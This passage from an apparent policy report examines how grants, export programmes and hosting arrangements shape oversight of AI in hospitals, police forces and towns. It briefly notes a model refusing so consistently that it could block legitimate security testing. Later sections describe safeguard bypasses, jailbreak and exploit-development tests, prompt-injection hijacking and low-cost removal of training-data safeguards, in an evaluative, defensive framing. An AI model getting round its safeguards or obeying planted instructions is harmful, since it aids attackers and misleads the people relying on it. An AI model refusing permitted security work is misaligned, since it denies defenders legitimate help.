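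The equipment controls governed what police bought, and the immigration rules govern how police deal with federal agents. Neither requires an evaluation of AI. The closest requirement in JAG is the facial recognition condition, which a police force can meet with a document, without giving any evidence about errors.

Financial penalties also have a mixed record. Since 2012, the bureau has cut 10 per cent from a state's own part of the JAG award if the state fails to implement the federal law on registering sex offenders. In the bureau's worked example, a state with an allocation of $3 million loses $205,000. By the early 2020s the Justice Department counted only 18 states as having substantially implemented the law. Many of the others presumably decided that complying would cost more than the penalty. The body armour rule is a better model because a force that ignores it cannot use the grant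 to buy the vest.

### Rural hospitals

The far larger Rural Health Transformation Program will give states $50 billion over five years, or an average of $200 million per state per year, according to KFF's *A Closer Look at the $50 Billion Rural Health Transformation Program* (2026). Congress created it in the same 2025 law that is expected to reduce spending on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, by more than $900 billion over a decade. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs it. Only states can apply, and they pass the money to hospitals and other bodies, some of which pass it on again before it reaches a vendor.

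The law does not set a share of the money for AI. States must spend it on at least three of ten permitted activities. One of these, according to an American Medical Association summary, is training and technical assistance to help rural hospitals adopt technology, including AI. The federal listing for the *Rural Health Transformation Program* (2025) also includes "tech innovation" as a goal. In practice, the push towards AI seems stronger than this wording suggests. In Alaska, where more than 200 local governments, hospitals and other bodies were competing for $272 million, a state lawmaker said the design "is almost directing us to AI", GovTech reported in *Do Alaska Rural Health Transformation Funds Point to AI?* (2026). Zionts and Tahir (2026) write in *Patients Wary of Governments, Companies Pushing AI as a Rural Healthcare Solution* that the programme is about to flood rural areas with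 AI health tools. They found little evidence on whether such tools improve health or access to care there.

Adding up the AI spending afterwards will be difficult. KFF Health News found that, after their first annual report, states must name the organisations and vendors further down the funding chain and say how much each received, but not what each supplied. CMS could learn that a hospital paid a company $400,000 without learning whether it bought a scanner or a system that decides which patients a doctor sees first. Alaska, Kansas and Oklahoma voluntarily describe in detail how recipients will use their awards. Florida and Nebraska do not, and South Dakota released a budget with nearly everything blacked out.

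A state could use the money for technical assistance to help a hospital run a local evaluation, but it is not required to, and the timetable discourages it. According to a summary from the West Virginia Governor's Office (2025), CMS will re-score every state each year on its progress, and states that have not enacted most of their promised policy changes by the end of 2027 risk having to return money. A state that spends the year testing two AI tools and rejects both has avoided a mistake, but it may find it harder to show progress than a state that buys 50 by summer.

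Uncertainty about future money makes hiring difficult too. In November 2026 states still did not know how much they would receive for the second year, according to *Trump Administration Delays Awards Slated To Improve Rural America’s Health* (Tribble, Zionts and Sable-Smith, 2026). A hospital can buy a year's software subscription with money that may not be renewed, but persuading a data analyst to move to a remote county on those terms is much harder. When the grant ends, a hospital with less Medicaid income may keep the software and lose the analyst.

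CMS has the power to change this. *Backed by Threat of Clawbacks, Feds Wield Tight Grip* (Tribble and Zionts, 2026) describes federal officials controlling where and how states spend the money, despite early promises that states would lead. The same officials could count a well-run test as progress, even if the hospital ends up rejecting the tool.

### America's export menu

States also subsidise the spread of AI abroad. The American AI Exports Program puts packages of American technology on a "menu" that US officials offer to foreign buyers. Each package must cover hardware, data systems, AI models, security and applications. The government promotes the package, prioritises reviews of the export licences it needs, and refers the deal to public lenders, but it does not give the buyer a grant. The law firm Pillsbury expects this public financing to include ExportAI, which the US export credit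 agency EXIM launched in May 2026.

Companies had submitted 78 applications when the window closed on 30 June, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). On 16 November the Commerce Department designated the first 33 consortia. Nineteen companies lead them, including Microsoft and IBM (Free Press Journal, *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*, 2026). The department now calls the scheme the American SI ("Super Intelligence") Exports Program. Applications opened on 30 November for a second route, which covers single deals that need only part of a package (Stan, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, 2026).

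The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) describes the packages as "vetted", which may reassure a health ministry that has nobody to test an AI model. The criteria are mainly about who owns the technology and how secure it is. American content should normally make up at least 51 per cent of the hardware's value, and no consortium member may be from a "country of concern". Consortia must describe their privacy and security measures and name the cybersecurity standards these meet. Officials then judge whether the package serves the US national interest. None of the listed criteria covers whether a model reads scans accurately or understands the buyer's language. Training for the buyer's staff is an optional part of the application.

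The programme could support testing without new rules. Consortia may ask for technical assistance and feasibility studies, and either could fund a trial in the buyer's country. The Commerce Department also houses CAISI, which already tests models. But applications came in at three times the expected number, and officials warned that Commerce and the State Department lacked staff for their growing commercial work, according to *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (IANS, 2026).

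The programme may add little to the spread of AI. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn that it could become a way of approving deals that companies would pursue anyway. In that case, making designation conditional on tests would also have little effect, because a company that did not need designation could decline it and sell the same package.

### Chinese finance and surveillance

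China has supported exports of surveillance technology for longer, so researchers have had time to study the buyers. Steven Feldstein's *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019) lists at least 75 countries that used AI for surveillance. Chinese companies supplied the technology in 63 countries and American companies in 32. Chinese sales pitches often came with cheap loans, including in Kenya, Laos and Uganda, which might not otherwise have had the technology. Feldstein also found AI surveillance in about half of advanced democracies, a larger share than among closed autocracies, so having the technology does not show that a government is repressive. These counts are seven years old and do not cover how each country used its system.

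In Ecuador, Chinese loans helped pay for a national emergency-response network with thousands of cameras, which a Chinese state company and Huawei built from 2011. Mozur, Kessel and Chan (2019), in *Made in China, Exported to the World*, reported that the footage also went to a domestic intelligence agency with a history of harassing political opponents. The police had far more cameras than officers to watch them, so Ecuador could not use the network well for its public purpose, but it still had enough capacity to misuse it. More technical help from the supplier might have improved the policing, but it would also have helped the intelligence agency.

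*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), by Beraja, Kao and colleagues, compares international deals in facial recognition. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import it from China, especially in years of domestic unrest. They did not similarly favour American AI or other advanced Chinese technologies, which makes it hard to attribute the pattern to ordinary trade ties. The imports also coincided with declines in the quality of political institutions, but did not necessarily cause them, since a government preparing a crackdown would have reason to buy the technology first. The study covers trade in general, so it does not show how many of the sales depended on Chinese loans.

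Sheena Chestnut Greitens gives more weight to ordinary demand in *Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports* (2020). Many governments and cities want help with crime, and Chinese companies offer a complete system they can afford. This is compatible with the trade data, because a mayor worried about robbery and a president worried about protests can want the same product. Warnings about Chinese equipment will therefore achieve little with the mayor unless somebody offers another way to reduce robbery.

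Export finance usually ties the recipient to a supplier. China's Export-Import Bank has generally required borrowers on its concessional loans to use Chinese contractors, and the American scheme exists to sell American packages. A hospital in Alaska that tests two products can spend its grant on the better one, but a ministry with a tied loan may be unable to switch to another country's product, however badly the first one performs. The ministry therefore needs to test the system before it signs, when it has the least access to it.

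### Paying for the check

Grants can pay for oversight, and many small recipients have no other money for it. JAG covers staff, training and technical assistance, and its permitted purposes include "planning, evaluation, and technology improvement", so a police force could legally spend its whole award on testing whether its existing software works. The usual obstacle is the size of the award, since a town due $2,000 cannot buy a $3,000 test or employ a tester.

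The state can pool these small sums. With the bureau's approval, it can count a project it runs itself towards the money it owes small towns, if the project directly benefits at least one local government that agrees in writing. Fifty towns due $2,000 each would have $100,000 between them, which could pay someone to test report-drafting software once for all of them and then check a sample of each town's reports.

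Refusing to fund AI until recipients can audit it would be a poor alternative. Large cities and hospital chains would keep buying it, while rural hospitals, which want the tools because they are short of staff, would have neither. Requiring tests without paying for them would be little better. Some potential recipients would not apply, and others would just file a document, as they can now for facial recognition.

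Officials also worry about delay. KFF Health News reports that Mississippi's governor vetoed a bill on transparency in the rural health programme because it would add bureaucracy, slow the awards and perhaps cost the state future funds. The fear is reasonable, since CMS scores states on their progress every year, and a testing rule would raise it too. The funder can address much of it by paying for the test as part of the purchase and pausing deadlines while the test runs. It can also limit the rule to tools that affect somebody's safety, liberty or medical care, so that towns can buy tools such as spellcheckers without testing them.

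## Hosted models and AI inside purchased software

Many recipients never choose an AI model. They subscribe to software for patient records, accounts or dispatch, and the vendor adds AI to it, often by sending requests to a model on another company's computers. The recipient then shares control of the system with at least two other companies, and each party has information the others lack.

### One request, there and back

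Suppose a doctor at a 25-bed hospital is sending a patient home and presses a button in the records software to draft a discharge summary. The vendor's code collects recent notes, test results and a list of medicines from the patient's record. A long record may not fit in the request, so the code includes only part of it and can leave out an old allergy before any AI model receives the request. The code then adds the vendor's standing instructions, such as to use plain language and to give only doses that appear in the record. It sends all this to the model provider using the vendor's account, perhaps through a cloud host. The provider may know only that the request came from a large software company.

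The provider's filters check the text next. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the filters on Fable 5, which are smaller AI systems called classifiers. They look for signs of a harmful task, such as building a cyberattack, in both the request and the answer. Anthropic sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. When they block a request, the user gets a notice and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. A discharge summary should rarely trigger a filter against hacking, but a hospital technician's question about how to find weaknesses in the hospital's network might.

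The model writes the summary, the vendor's software formats and displays it, and the doctor corrects and signs it. If a different model answered, the doctor will learn this only if the vendor passes on the notice. Contracts differ, but control over such a request typically divides as follows.

| | Hospital | Records vendor | Model provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs | The signed summary, and who opened the record | Often the full request and the draft | Requests and answers, usually for a limited time |
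| Model version | No say, unless the contract gives it one | Picks the model and decides when to change it | Releases and retires models, and adjusts the filters |
| Signs of misuse | Staff opening records they have no reason to read | Odd patterns among its customers | Harmful requests from any customer |
| Switching off | Can stop using the feature | Can remove the feature for every hospital | Can cut off the vendor or withdraw the model |

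Dividing the logs causes problems when something goes wrong. Suppose the patient has an allergic reaction and complains six weeks later. Finding out whether the vendor's code left out the allergy or the model ignored it requires the original request, which the hospital does not have. The provider may no longer have it either. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company required customers to accept 30-day retention of their data for Fable 5 so that it could investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards. A provider that deletes its copy after 30 days cannot help with a complaint made after six weeks. The hospital could ask the vendor to keep requests for longer, but then another company would be storing more of its patients' medical details.

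### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A government can also switch off a hosted model. Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected organisations. On 12 June, a US export-control order barred all foreign nationals, including US residents and Anthropic employees, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everybody late that evening (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

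The government's letter did not explain its concern in detail. According to Anthropic, officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who got past Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify software flaws. Anthropic then found that several less capable models, including a competitor's, could identify the same flaws. This account comes from the company that the order restricted, and Kahn notes that Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over being designated a "supply chain risk".

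The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services the next day, 19 days after the order. Anthropic promised to restore access as quickly as possible for customers who used the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft's cloud services, but gave no date.

About 100 security leaders asked the government to reverse the Fable 5 ban because it took a tool away from people defending computer systems, according to Stan (2026) in *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*. Martindale (2026), in *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*, reported alarm among European and Canadian leaders that American rules could cut off their projects. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) concluded that American developers' flagship products can be suspended with little warning. Anyone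 whose software relies on those products faces the same risk.

The direct harm to hospitals and towns was probably small. The models were three days old, so few vendors can have built them into products. Anthropic's other models kept working, so a vendor that had moved to Fable 5 could go back to Opus 4.8. However, a hospital that had tested summaries from Fable 5 would know little about the mistakes Opus 4.8 makes in its summaries. The harm would have been much greater if hospitals had used the model for two years and cut staff because of it, since they would have had one evening to find people to do the work.

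Fable 5 also came back slightly changed, with a new classifier that Anthropic had trained. The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but it also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. A customer that tested Fable 5 on 10 June would have received a slightly different version under the same name on 1 July.

Central control has an advantage, though. If a hosted model turns out to be dangerous, its provider can stop it everywhere within hours. Thousands of towns and hospitals acting separately could not do that, even if all of them noticed the danger.

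### AI in software already bought

Hospitals and town halls can acquire AI through an update to software they already have under contract. The vendor mentions the feature in the release notes and may turn it on by default, so there is no obvious point at which anyone would ask for test results.

American hospitals get predictive AI mainly from the companies that sell them patient records software. Predictive AI estimates things such as a patient's risk of falling ill again after going home. ONC, the US health department's office for health information technology, reports that 80 per cent of the hospitals using predictive AI in 2024 got at least some of it from their records vendor. Among customers of the leading vendor, 90 per cent used predictive AI, compared with 50 per cent of hospitals with other vendors.

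The vendor also makes a large difference to the use of generative AI, which writes text such as clinical notes. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, found that 49 per cent of hospitals with software from Epic, the market leader, had generative AI built into their records in 2024. The figure was 16 per cent for Oracle customers and 3 per cent for customers of CPSI/Evident, a smaller vendor.

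Everson and colleagues also compared hospitals that already had generative AI with those planning to get it within a year. Hospitals that checked most of their predictive models locally for accuracy, for bias and after installation were 12 percentage points less likely to already have generative AI than hospitals that did only one of these checks. The researchers suggest that adoption may depend more on the choice of vendor and the money to buy tools than on the ability to test them. The survey cannot establish this, because careful hospitals may have been waiting for better evidence.

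A hospital that buys AI through a records vendor can know that it has it, but in 5 per cent of hospitals the respondent did not know whether the hospital used generative AI, although the survey was meant for whoever knew most about its information technology. Hospitals also have more AI to keep track of each year. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that hospitals with any AI in 2025 used it for an average of nine of 16 listed purposes, from reading scans to suggesting billing codes.

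### What a test from outside can find

A hospital that cannot look inside a model can still compare the model's predictions with what happened to patients. The best-known example is Epic's alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to *Bending the patient safety curve*, Epic installed the alarm in hundreds of American hospitals before anyone had published a critical evaluation of it. One health system checked the alarm against its own records and found that it had missed 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis.

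*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) collected 22 such studies of Epic's models. It compares results using the AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient with the condition above a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 for the sepsis alarm, but three independent studies covering over 900,000 patients gave a pooled score of 0.65.

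In the University of Michigan's test, 6.6 per cent of patients had sepsis. At the threshold its researchers studied, the alarm went off for 33 per cent of these patients and 17 per cent of the others. At those rates, 66 out of 1,000 patients would have sepsis, and the alarm would catch 22 and miss 44. It would also go off for 159 patients without sepsis, so only about one alarm in eight would be for a patient who had it.

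The researchers refuted the vendor's figure using only hospital records, without the model's parameters. Outside testing can also show that a model works about as well as its vendor claims. Epic's deterioration index, which warns that a patient may need intensive care, had a pooled AUROC of 0.79, against 0.80 in Epic's own tests. A hospital that distrusted everything from Epic would have given up a reasonably good tool. But AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients, and Patel and colleagues excluded studies of what staff did with the warnings. A mediocre model might still save lives if its warnings prompt nurses to check patients again.

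Results from elsewhere are a poor substitute for a local test. One study of Epic's sepsis alarm at nine hospitals found scores ranging from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.72. Epic trains its models on data from a few hospitals, and other hospitals have different patients and record-keeping.

A small hospital can do a crude but useful version of this test. If it admits 1,000 patients a year, 66 have sepsis, and the alarm catches a third of those cases, a year of records would place the alarm's catch rate between about 22 and 44 per cent. That would be enough to reject a claim of 80 per cent, but not to tell whether the alarm works worse for a minority group with six of the 66 cases, because a single patient would shift that group's rate by 17 percentage points.

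Other questions are hard to answer from outside, however many patients the hospital studies, such as why a model gives the answer it does. A sepsis score might rise because a doctor has just ordered antibiotics, in which case the alarm only reflects what the doctor already suspected. The hospital can partly check this by counting only the alarms that came before the order, provided its records have exact times. For a fuller check, it would need a list of the model's inputs or a test copy of the software in which it could change one input at a time, and only the vendor can supply these.

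With a hosted model, a tester may also be unable to tell which part of the system failed. If a summary omits a patient's allergy, the fault could lie in the vendor's code, a filter that passed the request to a weaker model, or the main model. The hospital can count such errors without knowing the cause, but it cannot get them fixed unless the vendor investigates. Outside tests can show that a fault exists, but they cover only the cases somebody tried and can miss a fault that appears only with an unusual combination of drugs.

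Generative AI takes longer to check. A hospital can check a sepsis alarm against whether the patient developed sepsis, but to judge a discharge summary, somebody has to read the patient's record. If that takes a nurse 15 minutes, checking 300 summaries, as many cases as the town needed for its call sorter, would take 75 hours.

### How many hospitals test

National surveys of hospitals appear to show a rapid improvement in testing. In January 2025, Nong and colleagues published a study in *Health Affairs* based on 2,425 hospitals' answers to a 2023 survey, according to the University of Minnesota. They found that 65 per cent of hospitals used predictive models, Healthcare Dive reports, and that 61 per cent tested them for accuracy on their own data and 44 per cent for bias. Among the users, 79 per cent got models from their records vendor. In 2024, according to ONC, 71 per cent of hospitals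 used predictive AI and 82 per cent of those tested it for accuracy.

Most of the jump from 61 to 82 per cent reflects a change in what the researchers counted. ONC's 82 per cent includes every hospital that tested at least one of its models. Only 71 per cent tested all or most of them. On that stricter measure, ONC's figure for 2023 was 63 per cent, close to Nong and colleagues' 61, so the real rise was about eight percentage points. The share of hospitals testing most of their models for bias rose more, from 44 to 57 per cent.

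Even the stricter measure does not show which models a hospital tested. A hospital could test 11 models for billing and scheduling, skip the sepsis alarm and still count as testing most of its models. A further 15 per cent of respondents did not know whether their hospital had tested its models for accuracy, far more than the share who said it had tested none. Everson and colleagues, using a slightly wider group of hospitals from the 2024 survey, found that 47 per cent did all three kinds of check on most of their models and 33 per cent did none of the three on most of them.

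ONC's appendix gives these rates by type of hospital. The last column below combines the adoption and testing rates to estimate the share of all hospitals of each type that use predictive AI but did not report testing most of it for accuracy.

| Type of hospital (2024) | Use predictive AI | Users testing most models for accuracy | Users testing most models for bias | All hospitals using AI with most models untested |
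|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 37% | 41% | 31% | 22% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 86% | 76% | 62% | 21% |
| Small (under 100 beds) | 59% | 65% | 52% | 21% |
| Medium (100–399 beds) | 80% | 75% | 61% | 20% |
| Large (400 beds or more) | 96% | 74% | 61% | 25% |

Belonging to a hospital system makes far more difference to testing than size does. Small hospitals are nine percentage points behind large ones in testing for accuracy, but independent hospitals are 35 points behind system members, up from 22 points in 2023. A small hospital in a system can presumably rely on colleagues at headquarters, while an independent one has to find its own staff.

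The last column shows that an independent hospital is about as likely as a system member to be running models it has mostly not tested, and that large hospitals are the most likely of all. Independent hospitals that use AI test it much less, but most independent hospitals do not use it. This complicates the idea that AI spreads fastest to those least able to check it. Some independent hospitals may have held back because they knew they could not check the tools. Others may have wanted the tools but lacked the money, and so missed whatever benefit they bring.

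These rates probably somewhat overstate local testing by hospitals in health systems. The survey question covers tests that use data from "your hospital or health system", so a rural hospital in a system can answer yes when only the main hospital ran a test. A good result at one site doesn't guarantee a good result at another. Patel and colleagues' review includes a study of the deterioration index at seven Yale New Haven hospitals, where its performance scores ranged from 0.72 to 0.85. The answers are also self-reported, and about half of hospitals did not respond.

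Nong and colleagues suggest that hospitals may lack the money or technical skill to test AI, but also that some may underestimate the harm, have no financial reason to test or believe that nobody requires it, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that hospitals that built their own models tested more often than those relying on their records vendor. Building a model takes the same skills as testing one, so this difference is consistent with a lack of skill, but hospitals that rely on a vendor may also trust its product more than they should.

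Small hospitals seem to spend less on AI governance and safety. In a survey of 182 hospital leaders by the market research firm Black Book, small hospitals planned to give it a median of 2.3 per cent of their 2026 budgets for IT quality or safety, compared with 6.8 per cent for large systems (Advisory Board, 2025). This is a small commercial survey, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Formal rules are spreading. Fierce Healthcare's *AI use is common among health systems. Fleshed-out governance is not* reports that 70 per cent of finance chiefs surveyed in 2025 had some process for governing AI, up from 41 per cent a year earlier, though such a process may not include testing.

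Richwine and colleagues found that by 2025, 81 per cent of hospitals used some kind of AI and 77 per cent used generative AI. The 2024 estimate for generative AI was 32 per cent, but it counted only tools built into the records software. A closer comparison is the 61 per cent of hospitals that had such built-in tools in 2025, nearly double the 2024 estimate. The main use was listening to consultations and drafting the doctor's notes.

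The gap in use between types of hospital was smaller for generative AI than for predictive AI. After adjusting for other differences, hospitals in health systems were 24 percentage points more likely than independent hospitals to use predictive AI, but only 16 points more likely to use generative AI. The smallest rural hospitals lagged in using predictive AI but not clearly in using generative AI. Weaker hospitals' reluctance to adopt AI may therefore offer less protection than it did in 2024, and the tools are becoming harder to test.

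Richwine and colleagues studied adoption and suppliers but not testing, so the 2024 rates remain the better guide to testing. In its *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025), the American Hospital Association also asked hospitals what share of their AI tools come with information about training data and test results. The answers would help distinguish hospitals that neglect to test from those whose vendors tell them too little to know what to test for.

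There is much less evidence on small firms, and the hospital rates do not easily apply to them. A 12-person accounting firm has no equivalent of a hospital's IT department, and it probably accepted its software's terms with a click. One of the partners has to notice if the software starts to categorise expenses with AI. But the firm can check the results against receipts, and a mistake is more likely to lose a client money than to kill someone. Its oversight gap could therefore be smaller than a hospital's, even if it does no formal testing. A firm that lets the same software make payments without approval would need much more checking.

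### Whether the provider can watch instead

A provider or vendor may be able to monitor a system better than a small recipient could, most clearly when faults are rare. Suppose that one discharge summary in 10,000 contains a dangerous kind of error. At a small hospital that drafts ten summaries a day, the error would occur about once every three years, and staff would probably treat it as a freak event. Across a vendor's 500 such hospitals, it would occur once every two days, often enough to reveal a pattern.

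Providers also have far more skilled people. Anthropic says that it doubled the number of staff working on safeguards in the month before it released Fable 5, and that it worked with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private organisations to attack those safeguards for thousands of hours. When it changed the classifier in June, every customer got the new one at once. The argument for central monitoring is very strong for misuse such as hacking, because a town hall has no realistic chance of recognising a new technique for bypassing a model's safeguards.

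The argument is weaker for ordinary mistakes. A filter that looks for cyberattacks won't catch a patient summary that omits an allergy. To count such errors, the vendor needs to know what happened to the patient, and that information comes from the hospital. Vendors of medical records software are unusually well placed to get it because their software often holds the outcomes too. Epic stores more than 325 million patient records, so with its customers' permission it could compare predictions with results at every site and tell each hospital how well its alarm performs.

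A vendor that monitors its own product has an incentive to report good results. Epic's published performance figures for its sepsis alarm and for a model that estimates patients' risk of dying were well above what independent researchers found. The gap could have an honest explanation, because a model often does better in the hospitals where its developers tested it. Even so, a small hospital should not rely on the vendor's monitoring alone. It could ask for results from its own site and have a nurse compare 30 of them a year with patients' records. Thirty cases would not reveal a rare fault, but they could show that the vendor's figures were badly wrong.

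## Open weights: running a model without its developer

The 25-bed hospital that drafts discharge summaries with AI could stop relying on a model provider by running an open-weight model itself. It would then hold all the logs, choose the model version and keep patients' records on its own computers. It would also have to do and pay for the work the provider used to do.

### From download to working service

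Starting an open model takes very little skill. On Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, the Chinese company Z.ai gives one command to install the software for its *GLM-5.3* model and another to start the model. Building a service that doctors can rely on takes much more work. The last column below gives rough estimates for a small hospital.

| Step | What the hospital does | Task it takes over | Effort to do it properly |
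|---|---|---|---|
| Download | Copies the weights | Checking that the copy is genuine, reading the licence | A few hours per version |
| Compression | Stores the parameters less precisely, so that the model needs fewer chips | Checking that the smaller model works as well | Repeating its tests |
| Adaptation | Trains the model further on its own examples | Retesting the answers and the safeguards | Weeks of a specialist's time, and 75 hours of a nurse's to check 300 summaries |
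| Hosting | Runs the model on its own or rented computers | Access controls, logs, software updates | The chips, and part of an engineer's time for as long as the service runs |
| Use | Lets doctors send requests | Filtering, monitoring, responding to incidents | Some hours every week, and someone on call if patients' safety depends on it |

Compression and settings can change how well a model works. An 8-bit parameter takes half the space of a 16-bit one but is less precise. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, it ran an 8-bit version on its own cloud servers and reproduced two of Z.ai's benchmark results to confirm that compression had done no significant harm. It also found that maths scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without a particular prompt from Z.ai. A hospital that misses a detail like this may never notice that its model performs worse than the published scores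 suggest.

Adaptation can weaken safeguards by accident. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) further trained language models on harmless encyclopedia text, and one kind of safeguard, which developers add after the main training, quickly stopped working. A hospital that trained a model on its old discharge summaries could weaken the model's safeguards in the same way.

The chips are expensive for a small user. GLM-5.3 needs at least 217 GB of memory (Cornelißen, *GLM-5.3*, 2026). An H200 AI server chip has 141 GB, so the hospital would need two. If each costs $5 an hour to rent, running both all year costs about $88,000. Hosted access to the same kind of model is far cheaper. AISI estimated that a test run of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) cost $46 with GLM-5.2. If the hospital drafts ten summaries a day and each uses 10,000 tokens,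 a year's summaries would cost less than $20 at that rate. Prices vary with the task, but hosted access would still be cheaper if the true cost were a hundred times higher. Running the model itself makes financial sense only if the hospital chooses a much smaller model, finds many more uses for it or shares the chips with other hospitals.

Running the model also takes staff. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* lists access controls, logging, monitoring, policy enforcement and red-team testing (deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave) as work for whoever runs the model. If these tasks took half the time of an engineer who costs $120,000 a year, they would add $60,000 a year. Covering incidents at any hour would cost much more, because the 168 hours in a week amount to more than four full-time jobs. The hospital can avoid that expense by letting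 doctors write their own summaries when the system fails.

For this money, the hospital gains some kinds of oversight. Staff can look up the request behind a faulty summary if they kept the logs. AISI also points out that no provider can change or withdraw a model that somebody else is running. A test result therefore stays valid until the hospital changes something.

### Why nobody can recall the weights

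Anthropic could disable Fable 5 in one evening because customers reached it through services that Anthropic could cut off. Published weights are files on other people's machines. The developer has no full list of who holds copies and cannot delete them. It can publish a corrected version, but each user has to hear about it, install it and test it again. Someone using the model to attack computer systems will keep the old version.

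Developers therefore have to check models before release. In August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but delayed publishing the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Two weeks is a short time to examine a model whose release is permanent. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a review of policy on open models in several jurisdictions, found no commonly adopted standards for when or how to release advanced models openly. It proposes tiers of release, with the degree of openness depending on a risk assessment and demonstrated safety.

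A licence can impose duties after a model is released, but GLM-5.3's imposes few. It requires a security review only from organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model to others as a service, according to 凤凰网's Chinese-language news report *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). The hospital is exempt from this review, and so is any smaller company that might host the model for it.

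### What GLM-5.2 refused

For its July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI tested the model's safeguards by sending it 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a clearly stated malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI added a publicly known prompt for getting around safeguards. CAISI also ran the model as an agent on ten tasks that involved developing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a security flaw. The model never refused during these tasks, each of which allowed up to 300 messages.

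The likely explanation is that GLM-5.2's safeguards react to openly malicious wording. Authorized security testers routinely develop exploits, and an attacker's request can look exactly like theirs. A company that hosts a model can also check who the customer is and what else they have asked for. Nobody does this for a self-hosted model unless the recipient arranges it.

GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models CAISI tested, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the result does not show how useful the model would be to someone planning harm.

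The nonprofit SaferAI reported a worse result. GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. This is compatible with CAISI's finding if SaferAI's tasks, like the exploit tasks, had no stated malicious purpose. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test. Such consistency is reassuring as a defense against attackers, but it might obstruct a hospital's own security tester just as much.

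CAISI treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because it tried only prompts, and anyone running the weights can remove the safeguards. The larger Kimi K3 was no more restrictive. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploit development or offensive cyber operations in the joint British and American tests, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

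CAISI's hijacking tests may matter more to an honest hospital. In a hijacking attack, somebody plants instructions in an email or document to make an AI agent that reads it do something its owner doesn't want. None of the publicly available attacks worked on GLM-5.2. It also withstood more rounds of CAISI's automated search for new attacks than other open models, but fewer than the closed American ones. A hospital that let GLM-5.2 read incoming email would need to add its own protection.

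### Safeguards in the training data

Developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests after it has learned the relevant facts. O'Brien and colleagues instead tried to keep models from learning those facts. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, after filtering out text related to biological threats. Their strictest filter removed every document with at least two terms from a list, or 8 to 9 per cent of the total. The models did worse on questions about biological threats but no worse on unrelated subjects. When the researchers then tried to teach them the missing material, the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens, over ten times what the best existing safeguards could withstand.

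The improvement is large, but it starts from a very low base. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that reversing this safeguard would take less than $100 of computing, assuming the attacker has a suitable set of training documents and knows how to use it. O'Brien and colleagues think the documents will be the main obstacle, since the research set they used, together with its test questions, cost over $200,000 to create. But once one person assembles and publishes such a collection, others can copy it as easily as they copy weights.

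Maiwald and colleagues also experimented on protein language models, which learn patterns in protein sequences much as chatbots learn patterns in text. They trained models of up to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering out these proteins reduced performance on them more in larger models. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered ones improved only 36 per cent as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. For other proteins, they improved 99 per cent as much. However, further training on the missing sequences restored almost all the lost performance, at a cost of $47 to $79 for the largest model.

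Filtering also does not stop a model from using a fact in a document it is given. None of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood further training combined with supplied documents. They argue that a person who can find the document could read it without the model. This argument is convincing for simple facts, but less so for a technical paper that a novice would need a model to explain.

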